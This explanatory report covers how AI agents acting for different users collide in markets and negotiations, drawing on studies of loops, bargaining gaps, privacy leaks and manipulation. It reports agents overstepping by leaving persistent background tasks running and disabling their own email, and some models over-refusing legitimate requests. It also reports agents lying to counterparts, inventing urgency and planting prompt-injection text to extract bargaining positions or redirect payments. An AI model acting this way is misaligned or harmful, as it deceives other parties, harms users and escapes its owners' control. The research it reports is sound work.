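Rehm also found that agents now fail differently. In the older simulation, weak models often collapsed because individual agents took far too much. In Rehm's runs, a single agent almost never took more than the whole group's sustainable catch, but the group's total was still too high in about a fifth of the rounds when fish were plentiful. The diners who each hold two bookings cause the same kind of trouble, since no single request looks outrageous.

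But these agents fished for themselves rather than for users, and in each run they were all copies of one model. Assistants from different companies with conflicting instructions might find it harder to cooperate. A booking site, however, can enforce a limit of one table per diner.

### Recorded loops between language-model agents

For the paper *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 trying to break AI agents that had their own email accounts, chat access and computers. The last of four attempts to create a loop was a nine-day exchange between two of these agents, Ash and Flux.

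In the first attempt, a researcher asked Ash to watch its files until nothing changed. Ash checked for about three minutes and stopped. In the second, each check altered the file that Ash was watching. Ash handed the job to two background programs with no stopping rule and said the setup was complete. In the third, Ash and Flux discussed their projects, and Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a twin. Flux recognized the mistake after about six minutes and ended the conversation.

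In the fourth, the agents went beyond the follow-up questions in their instructions. They designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, and Flux set up a permanent task to check for new messages. The exchange used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), roughly the length of a short novel, so the cost was small. The permanent tasks are more worrying because they can keep running on an owner's computer after everyone has forgotten the original request.

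The researchers had begun these tests after a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. It turned out that a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep them talking.

None of this was a quarrel between users. Ash and Flux apparently had the same owner, and someone else set up their loop. The study does show that agents can overreact. One tried to protect a secret by disabling its own email program, without checking that the secret was gone. An assistant that judges scale so poorly could turn a minor complaint into a serious one.

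Agents belonging to many different people meet on social networks. *Agents of Chaos* mentions Moltbook, a discussion site reserved for AI agents, where 2.6 million registered in the first weeks. That figure shows how many agents could interact there, but not how often their exchanges run out of control or cause harm.

There is little evidence from consumer use. The recorded cases come from laboratories, simulations and simpler programs such as trading and pricing bots. They show that loops can happen and that some agents fail to stop them, but not how often two people's personal assistants escalate a dispute.

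### Automatic pauses

A circuit breaker for assistants can be simple. A limit in one assistant is enough to end a conversation that has merely gone on too long. If Ash had stopped after 20 messages without a new instruction from a person, Flux would have had nothing to answer. The limit also has to cover background tasks, or the assistant may end the conversation but leave a program running.

A contest is harder for one assistant to stop alone. If only one assistant pauses while bidding for the concert seat, its user loses the seat and the money already spent. This gives users a reason to choose an assistant that never pauses, just as Rita has reason to choose one that commits quickly. The pause has to apply to every assistant in the contest, and the ticket site or marketplace hosting it is usually best placed to impose one. When assistants deal directly by email, there may be no such organisation.

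A marketplace also needs to choose the trigger carefully. The number of messages is a poor guide, because a long exchange about a complicated holiday may be useful and three messages are enough to make three damaging complaints. The marketplace could instead count complaints between the same two users, or the money they have spent on a dispute. In the bicycle case, holding back any second complaint until the marketplace had decided the first would have limited the damage to $20 in total. But a trigger that is too sensitive would interrupt legitimate business, much as Flux's owner shut down an agent that was not in a loop.

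A pause works best when the loop itself is the problem. Share prices recovered after the flash crash because most companies were still worth about as much as before. But if two assistants have committed themselves to incompatible demands, they will still be committed when the pause ends. A waiting period before any commitment takes effect would help more in such cases. If Rita's and Robert's assistants could each cancel a booking within ten minutes of making it, they would have time to discover the clash and choose the fusion restaurant, though either assistant could still refuse to cancel first.

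## Exploitation of less capable assistants

A waiting period protects users whose assistants are about to clash, but it does little for a user whose assistant agrees to a poor price without conflict. Suppose two equally good assistants would settle on $55 for the bicycle, halfway between the seller's limit of $30 and the buyer's limit of $80. If the seller's assistant is weaker and concedes quickly, the price might be $42 instead. The seller then gains $12 rather than $25, while the buyer gains $38. Both users are notified that the sale is complete, so the seller may not realize she could have got more.

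Exploitation means that one user gets a worse deal because their assistant is less capable. In this example, it costs the seller $13. The definition doesn't require anyone to have meant to take advantage, although the everyday word suggests it. The buyer's assistant only has to bargain well. The two users together still gain $50, so whether such a case counts as conflict in the triad is a separate question.

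The low price of $42 could have causes other than exploitation. To test for exploitation, we would have to repeat the sale with a better assistant and change nothing else.

| Why the bicycle sold for $42 | Would a better assistant have helped? |
|---|---|
| Exploitation: the assistant cut its price at the first objection | Yes |
| Weak market position: ten similar bicycles were for sale in town | Not much |
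| Bad instructions: the seller wrote "sell today at any price" although she could wait | Only if it had asked her |
| Fraud: the buyer's side sent a forged report of a cracked frame | Perhaps, but some tricks work on any assistant |

In practice, these causes mix. A strong market position does little for a user whose assistant doesn't use it, and *LLM Rationalis?* found that models generally conceded more when their side was strong than when it was weak. Instructions can also affect the outcome when the models are identical. In the MIT negotiation competition that MIT Sloan described, users of ruthless agents lost out even though the other side's model was no better.

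### Project Deal

The best evidence involving real people and real goods comes from Project Deal, a staff marketplace that Anthropic ran in December 2025 and described in April 2026. Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco each had a $100 budget, which the company paid afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for their purchases and sales. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style, and their answers became their agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack. They could not consult their users, even to approve a deal.

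Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel. In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. People exchanged goods only for the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets, and they did not learn which market it was until they had answered a survey about all four. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

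Anthropic assigned the models at random, so it could compare how the same person, with the same belongings and instructions, did with each model.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per user | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
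| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 less | 0.015 |
| User's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the model made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so the effects on deals and prices are significant by that standard and the other two aren't.

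The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so a difference of $2.50 is substantial. In the real market, the average participant made about five deals, counting both purchases and sales, so losing $2.50 on each would cost roughly $13 in total.

Some individual gaps were much larger. A broken folding bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when Opus handled the sale and $38 when Haiku did. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 through Opus and $35 through Haiku. Opus asked for $60 and several buyers bid the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and then lowered its price.

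The source of the two extra deals is less clear. An item can sell only once, so an Opus agent may have won some trades that a Haiku agent would otherwise have made. The four markets had 782 deals in total, so the three that didn't count averaged about 199, slightly more than the real one. Two of those three contained Haiku agents, so weaker agents did not obviously reduce the total amount of trade.

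### What the participants noticed

People rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had made them. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily occur by chance (p = 0.345).

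Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The ranking is weak support for this because it came from only 28 people, and at least 20 of them would have had to prefer Opus for a significant result. Even if two thirds of all such users preferred Opus, a sample that small would fail to show a significant preference more than half the time. The fairness ratings are more persuasive because they are nearly identical, though an average of 4 could also come from deals that were unfair in opposite directions.

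Ordinary users would be less likely to notice than these participants, who saw the results of all four markets side by side, because someone who sells one bicycle sees only one price.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to whether items sold or to what buyers paid. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more. When Anthropic controlled for asking price, the difference fell to $1 and was not significant.

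The participants were Anthropic employees who volunteered to trade mostly cheap belongings with colleagues, using money the company had given them. Anthropic had not tried to make the market competitive or adversarial. Both models were its own, and only 52 people finished the survey. The price estimates cover only completed deals, and Anthropic warns that they may overstate the effect if Opus agents were better at finding promising trades. The experiment shows that a gap in capability between two models from one company can cost people money, but it does not show how large the loss would be in a shop.

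### Phones, cars and houses

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested more models on far more expensive goods, without real users. Nine models, from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o3, each played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. They bargained over 50 products from a set of 100 electronic devices, vehicles and properties.

Both agents knew the real retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's budget took five values: 20% above retail, the retail price, halfway between retail and wholesale, the wholesale cost, and 20% below wholesale. A negotiation that reached 30 rounds without a decision counted as a rejection.

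Zhu and colleagues measured how much users lose by having a weak assistant. They treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and three others as weak, and compared 39 cases in which every pairing had reached a deal.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Discount from retail | Price compared with two strong models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% higher |
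| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 7.6% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% lower |

A weak assistant cost buyers up to about 2% of the price, which would be $600 on a $30,000 car. It cost sellers 7% to 14% of the price, which would be a larger percentage of their profit. For example, a dealer who buys something for $80 and sells it for $86 instead of $100 loses 14% of the revenue but 70% of the profit.

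In the wider tournament, the seller's model also affected discounts more than the buyer's model did. Changing the buyer changed the discount by up to 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller changed it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

The public retail price probably explains much of this difference. A buyer whose assistant fails to bargain usually pays that price and loses only the discount, but a seller's assistant can lower the price to the seller's cost. The second-hand goods in Project Deal had no shared retail price as a starting point, and using a weak model cost buyers and sellers about the same amount.

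### Broken budgets and other mistakes

Some failures by an assistant benefit even an unsophisticated counterpart. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to prices above its user's budget 11.8% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 6.3% of the time, compared with 0.5% for DeepSeek-V3. This happened only when the budget was below the retail price, so the users at risk were those with the least to spend. Some sellers' agents also sold below cost. Qwen2.5-7B did this in nearly 18.5% of cases when the buyer's budget was too low for any profitable sale.

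When buyers had generous budgets, some of their agents paid more than the retail price. This often happened after the seller's agent asked what the buyer could spend. The buyer's agent revealed the budget, despite an instruction not to unless necessary, and the seller's agent then based its offers on that figure. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never overpaid in this way.

Buyers also settled too early when their budgets were high. Average discounts were nearly nine points smaller with the highest budgets than with the lowest, because many agents accepted the first price within budget. Part of that gap probably comes from the test's design, since a buyer with a low budget can accept only a low price. But the gap still suggests that a user who gives an assistant a high spending limit may pay a higher price as a result.

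Some less capable buyer assistants kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum, until they reached the 30-round cap. These deadlocks waste computing time and may prevent the user from making a purchase. The seller gains nothing either, so this isn't exploitation in the usual sense.

Zhu and colleagues deliberately did little to refine the agents' instructions, so a developer could probably prevent some of these mistakes. The weakest models in the study were already old in 2025.

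### Does the gap persist among newer models?

In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, the share of the gain still differed by up to 50 percentage points among models released in 2025.

Models from 2026 still differ in how well they negotiate, but by less than earlier models did. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated negotiations, Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69% of the available gain, GPT-5.5 61% and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, 52%. If $50 were available, as with the bicycle, Claude would capture about $35 and Doubao $26. The much older GPT-4o-mini captured only 19%, less than a simple program that gave up 30% of its remaining room to bargain in every round.

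Paying for a newer or more famous model did not guarantee a better result. Gemma-4-31B, whose weights anyone can download, captured 64%, more than GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than Opus 4.6. When Zhang and colleagues replaced invented prices with real Amazon price histories, the ranking stayed much the same, but stronger models tended to gain and weaker ones to lose, so realistic goods may widen the gap between them.

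In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over supply contracts in 9,840 negotiations. In one part of the study, they paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini. The table shows the buyer's share of the total gain.

| | Seller uses GPT-5-mini | Seller uses GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer uses GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| Buyer uses GPT-5.2 | 52.3% | 37.9% |

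The better model got its user a larger share whether it was buying or selling. As in Zhu and colleagues' results, a weak seller facing a strong buyer lost the most. That seller lost 14.4 points when it switched from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5-mini, while a buyer facing a strong seller lost only 2.7. GPT-5.2 earned more as a seller partly by holding out longer.

When models from different companies bargained, overall capability poorly predicted which model gained more. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's leading model in the study, kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to the leading models from OpenAI and Google. Google's Gemini-3-Pro got the larger share when it bought from either rival's model. Liang and Xu cannot determine which part of the companies' training produces these bargaining styles.

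The worst mistakes largely disappeared with better models. The agents had instructions to refuse any contract that would lose their side money, but the weakest tier of models still made such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the top tier. Nearly all the failures came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the two models that do not reason step by step before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model that does, had a failure rate of 2.9%.

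Current assistants are unlikely to make absurd deals that ruin their users, at least in tests like these, but some can still get noticeably better prices than others.

### The model or the instructions?

Project Deal found that the model mattered and instructions to be aggressive didn't. *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) found nearly the reverse. In that study, people wrote instructions for agents that would bargain over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get a similar one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents had $4,000 to divide.

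Participants' results varied widely, even though they all had the same goal. They wrote a strategy for each role, could test it as often as they liked, and earned a bonus that rose with the gain their agents made. The writers' characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about who had written their instructions. Using better models made "not much of a difference". *Agentic Interactions* calls the ability to get an agent to do what one wants "machine fluency" and describes it as a possible new source of inequality.

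Anthropic acknowledges some tension between the two findings, but both may be right. Project Deal compared a large model with a small one and tested only the aggressiveness of the instructions, after a short interview conducted by Claude. Imas and colleagues asked people to write a whole strategy themselves, which gave skilled writers more room to do well.

Liang and Xu also found that instructions can matter a great deal. In their negotiations, each extra round made a deal worth less, and the instructions stated how quickly it lost value for each side. These stated rates, which represented each side's patience, explained 90% of the variation in shares that the design could account for, while the model's tier explained only 8%. A firm can tell its agent to be more or less patient than the firm really is.

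The two kinds of loss feel the same to the user. They also overlap, because a more capable assistant might notice that "sell today at any price" is an odd instruction and ask about it. A test that gives every model the same perfect instructions would not measure this ability.

### Why it may be more than ordinary bargaining

One side often does better than the other in a bargain, so a poor price isn't necessarily a wrong. The argument that it is a harm starts from differences in the assistants people can use. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) traces the gap between people with strong and weak agents to differences in access to agents, their quality and their number.

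Access depends on whether an agent is sold in a person's country and whether that person can afford it and use it in their own language. Quality covers reasoning, speed, reliability, temperament and the ability to work with other software. The number of agents matters because a landlord with a hundred agents could bargain with a hundred applicants at once, while each applicant may have only one agent.

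If better assistants cost more, bargaining power will partly depend on income, and people who gain from their assistants' bargaining can spend the money on even better ones. Sharp and colleagues expect that many people will have basic agents but that inequality will continue in the most valuable uses. They add that people with fewer alternatives are likely to depend more on their agents, so a bad one would hurt them more.

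The loss is also hard to see. The user of a weak assistant never learns what a better one would have achieved, so they are less likely to switch, and developers face less pressure to improve it. The law may not help much either because, as Sharp and colleagues note, the disadvantage can build up gradually without any single, clearly defined wrong.

Small losses add up over many transactions. If a buyer lost $2.45 on each purchase, as in Project Deal, 200 purchases a year would come to a loss of $490. A retailer that gained the same amount on each of a million sales would collect $2.45 million. Even an excellent human negotiator can handle only a few deals at a time, but a company can use the same excellent assistant in all its deals at once.

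Competition for better assistants may also leave everybody paying more for little benefit. In Liang and Xu's negotiations between the two GPT models, each side gained by upgrading, whatever the other side used. But when both upgraded, the buyer's share fell only from 41.9% to 37.9%, and the total gain hardly depended on whether the models matched. Most of one user's gain from upgrading came from the other user. Stanford HAI concluded that people may need to bring the "best" agent to the table, which is sensible advice for each user but can't work for all of them.

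### People already differ in bargaining skill

Bargaining between people is already unequal, since some hate haggling and others do it for a living. Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that societies tolerate large differences in access to lawyers and financial advisers, and they leave open whether agents call for a stricter standard. If assistants only replaced one kind of unequal bargaining with another, it would be odd to treat the new kind as a special harm.

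Imas and colleagues also had people negotiate over the car themselves, and the results were, if anything, more spread out when agents did the bargaining. This comparison gives no sign that assistants make bargaining more equal, but it covered only one task and one way of writing instructions.

Another difference is that most shops don't haggle, so a shy customer pays the same price as a professional negotiator. If assistants make it cheap for shops to bargain with everyone, differences in bargaining ability will begin to affect these purchases too.

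### Assistants may help the weakest most

People who can't afford a lawyer or a broker, or who are too busy or too timid to argue, may gain the most from having any assistant at all. Pattison and colleagues argue that agents could give ordinary users help that is now available mainly to the wealthy, such as help challenging an unfair charge. According to *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, agents make it feasible to negotiate a lease or compare insurance policies when doing so wasn't worth the effort before.

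Sharp and colleagues cite several studies in which AI tools raised the productivity of less experienced staff. But they doubt that this would carry over to agents that do the whole job themselves, because the studies looked at people using AI as a tool.

Suppose a tenant who never haggles would pay the advertised rent of $1,500 a month. A basic assistant negotiates it down to $1,470, while a neighbour's expensive one gets $1,440. The tenant pays $30 more than the neighbour but $30 less than without an assistant. If the landlord now expects haggling and advertises $1,560 instead, the same $30 reduction leaves the tenant paying $1,530, which is $30 more than if neither side had an assistant.

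A gap between assistants therefore doesn't prove that the user of the weaker one is worse off than if nobody had one. None of these experiments followed weak bargainers in a real market before and after they got an assistant. Invisibility is a problem either way, because the tenant can't know that $1,440 was possible.

### A good assistant for everybody

The most ambitious remedy is to guarantee everyone an adequate assistant, which Sharp and colleagues call "universal basic agency". The idea draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that justice concerns the distribution of goods that people need whatever their aims in life. On this view, an assistant is such a good, and everyone is entitled to one that works well enough to be useful, even if some people have better ones. A government could run a public assistant or subsidise private ones.

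The evidence suggests that such a minimum could prevent the worst losses at a moderate cost. Liang and Xu's middle tier almost never accepted a loss-making contract, and Gemma, which is freely available, bargained better than some expensive models. But somebody still has to supply the hardware and expertise to run a free model and connect it to shops and payment systems.

With a minimum standard, the strongest assistants would still get better prices, and the minimum would need regular updates as they improved. Sharp and colleagues add that a single government supplier could lock people into one product and weaken competition. They are also wary of limiting the most powerful agents, which could hold back innovation.

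Some protection doesn't require a better model. Liang and Xu recommend automatically checking each contract's profit before an agent can accept it. An ordinary program can do the same for a consumer by comparing the price with the user's limit. This would have stopped the purchases above budget in Zhu and colleagues' tests, but not the sale of the folding bicycle for $38 instead of $65, if the seller's minimum was $38 or less.

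Users may be able to partly make up for a less capable assistant by talking with it. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu et al., 2026) compared agents that had only written instructions with agents that could consult a user during the negotiation. Across eight models and 11,200 runs, the side with a user gained 13.7% more on average. The increase was 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only a statistically insignificant 1.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. Talking with the user only before the negotiation produced about half of the average benefit.

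That result probably overstates how much most people could help a weak assistant, because the "user" was another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and the counterpart had no user to consult. Involving the "user" also made the agents about twice as likely to misbehave towards the counterpart, for example by giving it wrong information or inventing a reason to hurry.

### Matching assistants by ability

A marketplace could instead pair assistants of similar ability. This would prevent the most lopsided encounters, but it has several problems.

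Equal ability doesn't produce equal shares of the gain from a deal. When Liang and Xu had two copies of the same model bargain with each other, the buyer got 38% of the gain with GPT-5.2 and 91% with Qwen3-Max. A single ranking of models by bargaining ability would also be misleading, because a model can be a strong buyer and a weak seller, and its results depend on its instructions.

Weak assistants might do badly even when negotiating with each other. GPT-4o-mini agreed to a loss-making contract in 36% of its negotiations with copies of itself. Matching assistants of similar capability would protect its users from stronger models but not from these mistakes.

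People also choose whom to deal with for reasons other than the quality of the other side's assistant. Somebody who wants a particular bicycle has to deal with whoever is selling it. To match its customers, a shop would have to use a weaker assistant for those who had weaker ones, which it has little reason to do voluntarily. The marketplace could lend the weaker side a better assistant for the deal, but a marketplace that earns a commission has its own interest in the price and in closing the sale.

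A fixed price is simpler when a seller deals with many customers. If a shop quotes the same price to every assistant, no customer pays more for having a weak one. The shop and its customers lose the deals that only haggling makes possible, so fixed prices suit groceries better than used bicycles.

Independent testing could show users the gap between free and premium assistants without changing how anyone bargains. Sharp and colleagues suggest measuring how the two compare on standard tasks. A consumer organisation could have both kinds negotiate for the same goods and publish the prices they got. A user who learned that the free assistant paid $2 more per purchase could work out whether the premium one was worth its subscription.

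## Deception and manipulation between assistants

An assistant can also get its user a better price by misleading the other side. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, give the example of a used car whose seller asks $15,000 but would accept $12,000. She tells her assistant not to reveal this minimum, or that she is keen to sell. Suppose the car was also in a crash last June. Her assistant could then do four things that people easily confuse:

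| Act | What the seller's assistant does | Among human negotiators |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Declines to say what the seller would accept | Normal and expected |
| Bluffing | Writes that she won't go below $14,000 | Common, but people disagree about whether it is right |
| Falsehood about the goods | Writes that the car has never been in a crash | Usually misrepresentation or fraud |
| Planted instructions | Puts text in the listing that makes the buyer's assistant pay the full price against its user's wishes | No close equivalent |

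An assistant that withholds information can still reveal it by declining to answer only some questions. Suppose the buyer's assistant asks whether the seller would take $11,000, and the seller's assistant says no. The buyer's assistant then asks about $12,500, and the seller's assistant declines to comment. This implies that the seller would take $12,500. To keep her lowest price secret, her assistant has to decline every question about what she would accept, including those it could safely answer.

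A bluff misstates what the user is willing to do, which the other side can't check and usually treats with skepticism. A claim like "Another buyer has offered $14,000" has the same purpose but is about a fact in the world, so if no such buyer exists, it is a falsehood rather than a bluff. Some agents in Pan and colleagues' negotiations also told falsehoods by inventing reasons to hurry.

True statements about goods can mislead. If a car passed an inspection in May and crashed in June, a buyer who hears only about the inspection will get the wrong idea about the car. Whether the seller has to mention the crash without being asked depends on local law and on whether she is a dealer. A half-truth is riskier for her than silence, because courts can treat it as misrepresentation.

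A buyer's assistant can weigh pushy sales talk, such as "priced to sell, decide today", as the seller's opinion. A planted instruction instead imitates an order from the assistant's own user or developer. This technique, called prompt injection, can work because a language model receives its orders and the material it is reading as one stream of text. It is like forging a letter from the buyer telling his lawyer to pay. To distinguish a planted instruction from sales talk, it helps to ask whether the text would still have any effect if the buyer read it himself, knowing that the seller wrote it.

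### Assistants that give away their user's limit

Some assistants fail to keep their users' secrets. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, buyers' agents often revealed the budget when the seller's agent asked. Li and Shi built PrincipalBench to measure such failures. In this test, a simulated counterpart probes, flatters and invents deadlines, and other language models judge how well the assistant protected its user.

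An assistant can fail its user by stating the secret, giving in to an ultimatum, or hinting that the seller "seems pretty motivated". It can also keep the secret in the conversation but write "willing to take $12k" in the listing, or expose somebody else, for example by naming the other witnesses to an incident. An assistant that refused everything would get a perfect score on tasks that test only for these failures, so Li and Shi added tasks in which the only possible failure is refusing the user's own reasonable request, such as summarising her notes about the sale.

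Of the 13 models the researchers tested, nine mostly refused the right things, three refused far too much, and GLM-4.6 was in between. The table shows how often each failure occurred on the original tasks and on new ones the researchers wrote later.

| Failure | Nine selective models, original / new tasks | Three over-refusing models, original / new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Refused a legitimate request | 14% / 9% | 67% / 82% |
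| Leaked private information | 12% / 18% | 3% / 1% |
| Leaked a private limit, such as a lowest price | 2% / 9% | 0% / 0% |

Newer models were not necessarily better. Qwen3-32B was selective, while the later Qwen3.5-27B refused too much. GPT-5 also refused too much and failed 93% of the new tasks.

Li and Shi tried giving the models seven rules about loyalty, and also trained small models to imitate a model that followed the rules. Both methods reduced one kind of failure but increased the other. Li and Shi argue that this trade-off is a structural limit, which is a strong conclusion to draw from 75 tasks and a few methods. One of the two works at Pine AI, which sells agents that dispute bills by phone, so the firm has an interest in the problem.

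*MAGPIE* (2025) also tests for leaks, using negotiations among several agents. It compares agents that know exactly which facts are private, and face a penalty for disclosing them, with agents that must infer this from context. According to Li and Shi, it found large leaks even with explicit instructions, although its agents shared a goal and had no opponent pressing them.

An assistant can reveal its user's limit without stating it. Suppose a buyer's assistant always closes half the distance between its last offer and its user's limit, and offers $40, $60 and then $70. Each increase is half the previous one, so the offers are approaching a limit of $80. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) lists four such clues: how quickly an assistant replies, the pattern of its offers, the size of its concessions, and how many rounds it takes to settle. The paper proposes adding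 randomness to the assistant's behaviour, which makes the limit harder to calculate but presumably also makes the assistant sometimes concede more than it needed to. The paper considers only a counterpart that watches passively, and one that chose its offers to draw out a reaction could learn more.

Searching the text only for the figure would miss these leaks. *Loyal Agents* (2026) therefore separately scores whether the agent stated a private fact and whether another party could infer it from the reply and exploit it.

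A developer could also keep the exact limit in a separate program that tells the assistant only whether it may accept a particular offer. The assistant then couldn't reveal the figure directly, but a counterpart could still narrow it down if the assistant passed on the program's answers. Seven yes-or-no answers are enough to find one whole-dollar limit among 128. To discourage this, the program would have to answer only about binding offers, so that the counterpart would be committed to any offer the assistant accepted.

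### What a known limit is worth

Huang and colleagues tested what a supplier's agent does when it knows the purchaser's limit. The two agents had up to ten rounds to agree on a price, and the supplier's agent named its price first in each round. In one set of negotiations, the product cost 40 to make and the purchaser would pay up to 120. In the other, the figures were 70 and 150, so both sets had a gain of 80 to divide.

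The researchers varied what the supplier's agent knew about the purchaser. It had no extra information, a vague hint of urgency, or both the purchaser's exact limit and confirmation that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier.

When it had the exact limit, the supplier's agent opened with a higher price and conceded less. It captured up to 56% of the gain in the first set (a price of about 85) and 68% in the second (about 124). An even split would have put the prices at 80 and 110.

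More information didn't always help the supplier. A vague hint of urgency slightly reduced its share in the first set and increased it in the second. In the second set, almost no negotiation ended in a deal when the supplier's agent knew that the purchaser had no alternative but didn't know the purchaser's limit. The purchaser lost more from this partial leak than from a complete one. The agent may have overestimated what a desperate purchaser could pay.

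Each condition seems to have had only three runs, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The researchers also gave the supplier's agent the limit directly, so the experiment measures how an agent uses a leaked limit but not how often it would obtain one.

### Lies without instructions to lie

Agents also make false statements without being told to. In another of Huang and colleagues' simulations, two drones explored a grid whose squares were worth between −1 and 2 points. The first drone's agent saw every value and reported the values of that round's target squares to the second drone, which chose its square first and had no other way to learn the values. Both agents had instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own second.

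In one round, the first drone reported that a square worth 2 points was worth 0 and that a square worth 1 point was worth 2. The second drone took the square worth 1, leaving the square worth 2 for the first. The team earned 3 points, the same total it could have earned with honest reports, but the first drone got 2 of them instead of 1.

Over eight runs, 72 of the 128 reported values were false, and every run contained some false reports. A few may have been mistakes, but most swapped 1s and 2s, as an agent would do to steer its partner while remaining believable.

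These drones were on the same team, and the instructions gave the first drone a reason to lie that did not harm the team. Assistants negotiating a price for different users have a stronger motive to lie, but they also have more ways to check each other's claims. The second drone had to believe what it was told, whereas an assistant buying a car can ask for the service record.

### Planted instructions in the MIT competition

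In the MIT negotiation competition, the agent that claimed the most value for itself planted instructions in its messages. Vaccaro and colleagues describe how these instructions made counterparts reveal their bargaining positions. Whenever a counterpart then offered terms worse than the position it had revealed, the agent asked how it was supposed to accept them, a technique from a popular book on negotiation.

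The method put the agent in the bottom 4% on counterparts' ratings of the experience. This kept it from winning overall, because the competition also counted how satisfied the other side was. That penalty might not exist in a real sale, where the other side's assistant doesn't usually publish a rating and its user may never read the conversation.

The entrant worked for a company that sells AI negotiation tools to large firms, so people in the business know about the technique, though this doesn't show that the company uses it. An entry that did better overall included protections against counterparts trying to extract its strategy. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and still ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed, so an agent could do very well without attacking anyone.

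The competition used only one small model. A Microsoft experiment with a wider range of models found that whether planted text works depends heavily on which model reads it.

### A simulated market of restaurants and builders

For *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers built a market in which customers' assistants dealt with businesses' agents. The main version had 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extra features, such as live music. The customer's assistant searched for businesses, questioned their agents, received proposals and paid for one.

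The researchers measured each customer's gain as the value of having the request met minus the price, and set that value at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $15 on average, it is worth $30 to the customer. A customer who buys it for $13 from a suitable restaurant gains $17, while one who buys it for $11 from a restaurant without the required live music is counted as losing $11.

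GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain when they were given the three businesses that best matched each request. Results were worse with an ordinary search that matched only menu items, but the commercial models still beat a shopper who always chose the cheapest place with the right menu without checking its other features. Poor search hurt small open models more.

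When the number of results rose from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most assistants contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but didn't make better choices.

To test manipulation, Bansal and colleagues let some businesses put dishonest text in their descriptions, including fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, and both mild and strong planted instructions.

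| Customer's assistant | Fake awards, reviews and scare stories | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Resisted | Resisted |
| GPT-4.1 | Mostly resisted | Mostly resisted |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mostly resisted | Some weakness to the strong form |
| GPT-4o | Paid dishonest businesses more | Often sent them every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Paid more, especially for fake awards and reviews | Often sent them every payment |

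Users with weak assistants are thus exposed to fraud as well as hard bargaining. The best models of 2025 resisted text that completely fooled others, but the attacks were fixed in advance, and neither side in this market learned from experience. A dishonest business could keep rewriting its description until one version worked.

### Why the first offer usually won

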